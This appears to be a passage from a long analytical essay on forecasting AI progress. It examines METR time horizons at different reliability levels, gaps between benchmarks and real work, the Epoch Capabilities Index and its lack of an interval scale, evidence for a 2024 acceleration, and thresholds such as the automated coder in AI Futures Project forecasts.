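METR's measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, whereas the model makes them about three times shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, while the model predicts 44 minutes at 80 per cent. For Opus 4.6 it predicts 3 hours 51 minutes, over three times the published 80 per cent figure of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Some of that gap arises because the logistic curve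 is too flat, but none of Barry's versions in the table closes it. The version that counts all the short tasks as solved comes closest, with a prediction of 2 hours 54 minutes and a fitted value of just over two hours.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI system. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every attempt, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about one task in 32. So a system's failure rate per minute must vary greatly between tasks.

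This variation changes the shape of the curve. Suppose that most tasks have a low failure rate and progressively fewer have higher ones, following an exponential distribution. Averaging Ord's formula over all of them gives

p = h / (h + t)

which is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. The 80 per cent horizon is then a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon instead of a third. Ord's assumption may still describe what happens within a single task, but a forecaster who applies one failure rate to every task will expect too much at 80 per cent.

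Nobody has measured a 99 per cent horizon. Extrapolating METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 per cent reliability gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while Ord's figure is 10 minutes, and neither deserves much trust. Kwa estimates that measuring the horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of length. Far fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks would have to be faulty, because even a perfect system would fail those.

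The 80 per cent horizon has doubled about every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50 per cent horizon. If that continues, requiring higher reliability delays the date when AI can complete tasks of a given length, but doesn't change how fast that length grows. In Ord's model, the 99 per cent horizon is about six doublings behind the 50 per cent horizon, a delay of three and a half years if each doubling takes 207 days, or 18 months if each takes 89.

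### Tests and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He objects that many of the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people and drew them from its researchers' peers, an unrepresentative group.

METR's own researchers had listed the main ways in which their tasks are unrealistic. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI systems, and few penalise a single mistake. METR also acknowledges that top engineers would have been faster than the people it timed. Kwa responds that the slope of the line matters more than the horizon of any one system. If everyone METR timed took three times as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is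 a good answer to the complaint that the group was biased. The group's small size is a bigger problem for the longest tasks, for which METR has hardly any timings.

Adam Scholl's essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems, which combine remarkable abilities with failures at things people find easy. The strong relationship between human time and AI success in METR's own tasks counts against this, but the relationship does not hold everywhere. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with whether AI systems could do it, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours of work, and he says he still doesn't know why.

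Even where human time is a good guide, horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems misread what was on it. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

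The growth rates in the other domains looked more alike. If the horizon for visual computer use also doubles every seven months, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to a delay of three to four years. That delay would matter a lot for forecasts of office automation, but visual computer use would still eventually reach the same horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared clean and messy tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar problem or surroundings that change during the task. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest tasks were much tidier than most jobs, so this comparison provides little evidence about the messiest real work.

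The time a task takes also depends heavily on familiarity with the project. Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on real programming problems from METR's own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a system with a 12-hour horizon could do work that would take an experienced employee between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. Using METR's raw horizons to forecast when AI could replace established staff would therefore give too early a date.

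As long as AI's time horizon on real work grows as fast as it does on tests, all of these gaps only delay the forecast. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it grows more slowly. Using OpenAI's data on how its staff used AI for research, he reports that the 80 per cent horizon on this work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If he is right, the gap between tests and real work is widening, and a fixed delay cannot correct for it. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff choose which jobs to give to an AI system, so they may give it harder ones as it improves. But the data provide evidence about real work, which METR's original tasks could not.

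METR has since begun testing less tidy work itself. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The systems did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

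One explanation is that developers can easily train a system by rewarding it for a program that runs or a correct sum, but it is much harder to reward a good choice of research question, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Kwa points out that developers can train on any task that METR can score automatically. The original tasks may therefore come from the kind of work in which AI improves fastest, which is a reason to doubt that the slope will be the same for other kinds of work.

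### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's graph uses a logarithmic scale, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and asked whether the two steps are equally difficult for an AI system.

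METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve that never falls. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, so a task that only the best systems solved counted as hard. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty for the AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

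They checked the result by leaving out groups of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing ones. On average, the flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same answers.

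Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed. They also scored each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled to fit METR's graph, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from the flexible curve were. METR's line may therefore track growing ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are slightly wrong.

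The labels matter more when forecasters extend the line beyond the existing tasks. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty rises between tasks that take a day and tasks that take a month. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a small gain in ability could take systems from two-day to two-week tasks. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could almost stop growing even while ability improved as fast as before. A forecaster who extends METR's line to a month assumes that neither will happen.

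There is also an argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. A system that could do everything people can, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. Kwa agrees that this is a good argument but says there is little evidence about how sharply growth would accelerate. In a model by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, changing the setting for this acceleration can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

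It is unclear what METR would measure for tasks that take months or years. Nearly all such work involves other people, while every task in METR's January 2026 set is self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could replace someone on a three-year project while getting a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole project without help. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the system works with a person.

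## Benchmark scores, combined indexes and the lack of a unit of capability

METR's tasks are mostly software work, but forecasters who want a broader record can use many other benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics to common sense. Most are scored as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and these percentages extrapolate badly. Researchers have therefore combined many benchmarks into an index with a longer and straighter trend, although equal increases in the index may not be equal amounts of progress.

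### Floors and ceilings

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were unsolvable as written, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

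A straight line through these two scores rises by 6.6 percentage points a month. It passes 100 per cent within two weeks of the second score and reaches about 177 per cent a year after that score. Models may keep improving at mathematics, but this test is what researchers call saturated, meaning that it can no longer measure the improvement.

The bottom of the scale causes a similar problem. GPT-2, released in 2019, was much better than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. A forecaster who sees only zeros cannot tell whether the models are one year or ten from solving their first problem. The floor and ceiling may also differ from 0 and 100 per cent. Guessing on a four-option test gets about 25 per cent, and faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100.

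A benchmark measures progress only while the best models score in the middle of its range. After that, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the forecaster has to start a new graph.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates it with the method that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. They assume that

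score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-curve again, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. When the slope, α, is large, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the questions to passing most of them.

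The table applies the equation to three models, using Ho and colleagues' estimates of their capabilities. The two benchmarks are imaginary, with difficulties of 1.5 and 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

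On the easier benchmark, the gain in score from GPT-4 to Claude is more than twice the gain from Claude to GPT-5. The gain in capability is only about half as large. The two comparisons differ because GPT-5 is close to the benchmark's ceiling, so its score understates its improvement over Claude.

The researchers have to work in the other direction, from scores to capabilities. Rearranging the equation gives

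C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose GPT-4 has a score only on the easier benchmark, GPT-5 only on the harder one, and Claude on both. On the easier benchmark, GPT-4's capability is 0.10 above the benchmark's difficulty and Claude's is 0.47 above it, so Claude leads by 0.37. On the harder one, Claude's capability is 0.53 below the difficulty and GPT-5's is 0.15 above it, so GPT-5 leads by 0.68. GPT-5 is therefore 1.05 ahead of GPT-4, even though they share no benchmark.

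Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the data. The paper used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so these have to be chosen. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its public index, the ECI, Epoch AI instead set the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of the paper's units equal to about 24 ECI points.

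A single number cannot describe a model completely. Claude models tend to do better on a coding benchmark than their estimated capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted equation explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores.

### The forecast to October 2028

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this trend for three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The projected increase is about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

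Since few people have a feel for such units, they also converted the forecast into a METR time horizon. Among models with both measurements, the best fit was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On this basis they forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. The formula gives these figures only if a week has 168 hours. In working weeks of 40 hours, 17 weeks becomes about 71, or well over a year of work.

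The forecast depends heavily on the year in which the data start. When Ho and colleagues included the sparser scores from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for 2028 fell to about 3.8. The same formula converts 3.8 to a task length of roughly 210 hours, or five working weeks. The two forecasts differ by less than a fifth on the index but by more than tenfold in task length.

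Ho and colleagues also found that their method, if applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Every record-setting model after that date was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The forecast has done well so far. Its rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year, which takes the trend from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 161 in June 2026. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, a score of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 159 to 166. This comparison covers less than a year of a three-year forecast and tests only the index. The conversion into working weeks remains untested because METR has no tasks anywhere near that long.

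### One set of results on different axes

The ECI rises in a fairly gentle straight line, suggesting steady improvement, while METR's time horizon curves sharply upwards when plotted on a linear axis, which makes progress look explosive. In a 2026 essay, the researcher Gregory Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures AI capability itself.

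The equations support the first half of this claim. METR's curve for the chance of success on a task of length t, for a system with time horizon h, can take the form

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This is the ECI's equation, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. If that capability rises linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially.

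The table uses data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The last two columns come from METR's original 170 tasks.

| Model | Released | ECI | Average score on METR's tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 36% | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 48% | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 56% | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 65% | 1 h 31 min |
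| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 70% | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 75% | 4 h 49 min |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the average score by 34 percentage points, while the horizon grew 26-fold. Lewis finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points gained on METR's tasks.

METR has a reason for choosing an exponential, since AI success on its tasks depends on the logarithm of the time humans take. Lewis accepts this, but suggests that the logarithm reflects something about people more than about AI. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions often use a model in which the time rises exponentially as a question gets harder for the person answering it. In that model, a small increase in a person's ability shortens the time for every task by the same proportion. If this holds for METR's tasks, steady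 gains in an AI system's ability would multiply its horizon by a constant factor each year.

Lewis thinks the reverse argument has absurd consequences. On that argument, time is the true measure, since employers pay for work by the hour, so steady gains on tests hide exponential gains in ability. After METR's correction, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between these two versions, released ten weeks apart, would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Each doubling would likewise add as much as all the progress before it.

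This is a good reason not to read the horizon as an amount of intelligence. It is a weaker objection if the horizon is used to measure useful work, because a system that can do week-long projects may be worth far more than one that can do day-long projects, even if the extra ability needed is small.

### Why the data do not fix the distances

A forecaster would need an interval scale to tell whether capability is growing steadily or explosively. On such a scale, equal differences in the number always mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Calling one model twice as capable as another also requires a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because ratios of temperatures are meaningful only on a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as kelvin.

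Benchmark results can put models in order, but they cannot supply these distances without further assumptions. Suppose that each benchmark has its own rising curve, g, so that

score = g(C)

C can be replaced with another quantity that rises whenever C does, such as e^C, if every benchmark's curve is redrawn to match. The distances between models change, but their order and their predicted scores on each benchmark stay the same, so the scores cannot be used to determine which version is right.

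The ECI avoids this freedom by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape once it has been shifted and stretched. Lewis doubts this, and benchmarks do follow the shape with varying accuracy. The data also don't settle which shape to use, since the fit was just as good when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. On the S-curve, going from 85 to 95 per cent on a benchmark takes three times the gain in capability needed to go from 50 to 60, whereas on the straight line the two steps are equal.

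Lewis concedes that the choice of curve probably makes little difference to the broad trend. If he ignores the distances between models and numbers them from worst to best, their ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their ECI scores. But this also means that the rising line may depend heavily on how often companies release models. A company that splits one large improvement into a hundred small releases makes the ranking climb a hundred places instead of one, although the final model is no better.

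Suppose researchers overcame all of this by building benchmarks that discriminate equally sharply. An extra unit of C would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, much as a 100-point lead in chess ratings implies the same odds of winning at any level. This would give researchers an interval scale for answering benchmark questions, but Lewis points out that it still wouldn't be a scale of mathematical or programming ability. If one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50 per cent better.

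The lack of an interval scale also affects ordinary comparisons between models. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimate that it was larger, at about 1.0 units compared with 0.6. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 less surprising, or that their estimates for early models are unreliable. If Lewis is right, the two steps may also have no exact sizes to compare.

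The same difficulty affects claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. The best ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. That means progress has been accelerating if true capability grows exponentially with the ECI, but slowing if it grows with the ECI's logarithm. Without an interval scale, neither claim follows from the scores.

### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

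A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale than a gradual one. Smoothly stretching a scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after any date by almost the same factor, so it can gradually curve a straight line but cannot put a sharp corner in it. Epoch AI believes it has found such a corner, dated to 2024.

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Some of the uncertainty arises because some early models have been tested on few of the benchmarks. GPT-4's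 score, for example, had an interval of 115 to 133, which is wider than the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ho and colleagues found a speed-up of 1.95 times at about the same date. On simulated data with no acceleration, their test gave a false positive 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. They add that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single abrupt change in slope.

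Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. It tested each by hindcasting on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

The first three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it is unclear how progress accelerated. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration.

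Lewis offers another explanation for the three positive results. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He estimates that these discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so the same gain in capability raises the score more. The ECI's equation is supposed to correct for this by estimating α separately, but the correction depends on all the curves having the same shape. If they don't, some of the extra sharpness may show up as extra capability. The new benchmarks also test what reasoning models do best, which may have shifted what the index measures in those models' favour.

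METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. The short ones are single steps, while the long ones are chains of steps that all have to succeed. A system with a 98 per cent chance of completing each step will finish a 50-step task 36 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to 99 per cent, which would hardly be visible on the single steps, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. So steady improvement could look like acceleration when the best systems move from the short tasks to the long ones. The same difference in sharpness would explain Barry's odd finding that Opus 4.6's horizon falls when he counts all the short tasks as solved.

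If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizon do not confirm each other, because both moved to sharper reasoning tests at about the same stage. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with relatively low sharpness throughout, fits his account. But Epoch AI explains that result differently. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

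Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. He has shown that the effect could exist, but not that it is large enough to produce the whole speed-up. Epoch AI limits its conclusion mainly to mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. A real acceleration in those two fields seems likely. The evidence that AI capability in general has accelerated is much weaker, partly because almost no benchmarks exist that could show it.

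The doubts raised in this dispute about a benchmark trend's scale and choice of tests also apply when such trends are used to assess later progress. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, in an assessment that included a trend in Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

### What forecasters can still predict

Lewis's argument mostly doesn't affect the order of the models. A model with a clearly higher ECI will probably do better on most tests of the same kind, though a specialized model may do better in its own field. Close scores don't establish an order. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, with intervals that overlap almost completely.

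Forecasters can also predict the metric itself. Ho and colleagues forecast about 192 ECI points for October 2028, and anyone will be able to check that forecast without having to settle what capability is. They will need to allow for revisions, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive. For example, the score for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between two editions of the data.

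Some rough comparisons of distance may also be possible. Lewis notes that people can often rank differences without a proper scale. Most would agree, for instance, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, few would dispute that GPT-5 is further from GPT-2 than from o3. But there is no such agreement on the exact ratio of two distances, which a forecaster would need to show, for example, that the pace of progress has doubled. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad overall summary, because people already care about the quantities they record.

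### Costa's audit of the data

Even forecasts of the metrics depend on thin data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. It is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems himself, so his percentages describe only his sample.

He first looked for systems with both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, which a forecaster would need to predict one from the other. He found 43 systems with a computation estimate and 26 with a horizon, but only seven with both. He had no computation estimate for any closed model (one the public cannot download) released in 2026, while the METR measurements in his data covered only closed models.

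Costa used only time horizons from METR's newer set of tasks. Epoch AI, which uses horizons from the original tasks, lists 15 models with both figures, and more than half of them can be downloaded. This is still a small sample, and it includes few recent leading models.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73 per cent, came from METR. These results share the same tasks and methods, so they are not independent of one another, and an error in the tasks could affect them all. But his count exaggerates the concentration because it includes two horizons for each of the 26 systems in METR's results, one at 50 per cent success and one at 80 per cent. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58 per cent.

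Costa's last test examines how replacing METR's old tasks with new ones changed the measured horizons of seven systems. If the change had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor, a graph of the new horizons against the old, with logarithmic axes, would have a slope of 1. Costa got a slope of 1.21, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, two systems whose horizons differed tenfold on the old tasks would differ about sixteenfold on the new ones, and a steady trend would have a doubling time about 17 per cent shorter, without any change in the systems.

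Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that detecting a departure of 10 per cent would take about 31 systems tested on both sets, if they were spread over a similar range. He also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When he converted the scores to log-odds, as the ECI's equation does, the slope was 0.98, close to the 1 that a simple shift would give. It was 1.31 with the raw percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms.

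## What level on the curve would count as transformative

Even with a perfect metric, a forecaster would have to decide which level counts as transformative. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares object that, as with perplexity and chess, nobody knows which level corresponds to which event in the world. So they do not try in *If Anyone Builds It* to predict when someone will use 10²⁷ FLOP to train an AI, or what would follow. If the metric is computation, better algorithms also keep changing what a given amount of it can achieve.

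Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the benchmarks measure little that matters. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, this is a crucial difference between the forecasts of Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and those of the company Mechanize.

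The objection is hard to answer for the ECI because a score of 190 has no meaning outside the tests used to calculate it. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of skilled work, which employers already pay for. A forecaster can ask what kind of work would change the world if AI did it, and how long that work takes people.

### One month of work

Kwa and colleagues' threshold was one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the number of doublings still needed was

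log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

That count applies to METR's own tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, so AI systems need another 5.3 to 6.6 doublings there. The table assumes that horizons grow at the same rate in both domains.

| Doubling time | 167 hours on METR's tasks | Where horizons are 40 times shorter | Where they are 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | April 2028 | August 2028 |
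| 131 days | June 2027 | May 2029 | November 2029 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2031 | January 2032 |

At the fastest rate, a hundredfold gap in ability delays the date by only about 19 months. This is why forecasters who trust the exponential worry so little about choosing exactly the right threshold. But the delay stays small only if later doublings come as quickly as earlier ones. Suppose the first doubling takes T days and each one after it takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

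T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply n × T if r is 1. The next table starts from a doubling time of 131 days.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to 167 hours on METR's tasks | Months to 167 hours where horizons are 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 14 | 29 |
| The same | 16 | 45 |
| 10% longer | 19 | 73 |

The three assumptions give almost the same date for the first threshold, so the next year of data could hardly distinguish between them. Their dates for the second threshold differ by more than three and a half years. If horizons stopped growing at 200 hours on METR's tasks, systems would pass the one-month mark on those tasks but stop at two hours on the visual tasks. A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold therefore depends even more on the fourth premise, that the curve will continue.

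It is also unclear how AI with a one-month horizon would affect the world. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An engineer might have to step in eight times during a project to help an AI system, for 15 minutes each time. A better system might need help only four times but make subtler mistakes that each take half an hour to fix, so the engineer would still spend two hours helping it. To estimate productivity gains from a horizon, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them.

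### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses a threshold based on what an AI company would choose to do. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and then much else. They expected superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, which would meet the definition of transformative AI. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

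The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's current model is the automated coder. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has one when it would sooner lay off all its human software staff than give up AI for programming. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments, followed by a system at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. An automated coder would not be transformative AI on its own, but it matters in these forecasts because it might speed up AI research and so bring the later milestones closer.

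To predict from METR's graph when the automated coder would arrive, the forecasters had to guess its time horizon. In the original model behind *AI 2027*, which used a similar milestone, Lifland put the threshold at ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. These guesses differ by a factor of about 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take a year and a half at 89 days each and more than three and a half years at 207 days each. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

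### Faster than exponential growth

The original model gave roughly 40 per cent of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. One argument for this curve is that a system able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. The forecasters also thought that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the one before. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be harder.

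A computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code in 2025 and strongly criticised this curve. With r at 0.9, the total given by the formula above can't exceed ten times the first doubling. The model's first doubling took 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also entered the 10 per cent as a fixed number, with no allowance for error.

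titotal doubted the argument about skills as well. An amateur can often get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs experience, and AI developers have far fewer examples of such projects to train on. He also fitted two different curves to METR's data almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then.

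Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several corrections, including that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical results, and offered titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended using judgement where data were missing, arguing that the alternative was to leave out factors that obviously mattered. He still thought that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Even without this built-in acceleration, he said, the model gave more than a 10 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

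titotal was right that METR's data could not justify this particular curve. A plain exponential does not avoid the difficulty, though, since it also makes a claim about tasks far longer than any that METR has tested. The forecast therefore depends mainly on a guess about acceleration, the setting that can move the project's later model from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this setting, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range.

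### Coding uplift as a threshold

The AI Futures Project reached a similar view in August 2026 and began to favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The number of doublings needed is

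log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2

which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. If the threshold is 32, as in the full model, the date moves by less than four months. So uncertainty about the threshold matters much less here than it does with time horizons.

The current level of uplift matters more. If uplift in August 2026 was only 1.2, the same calculation gives 2029, and at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it gives 2030. The estimates of growth come largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first was the median for 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer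 on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had sped them up.

The AI Futures Project found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same three people chose the uncertain numbers for each method and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

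### How the forecasts have changed

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 |
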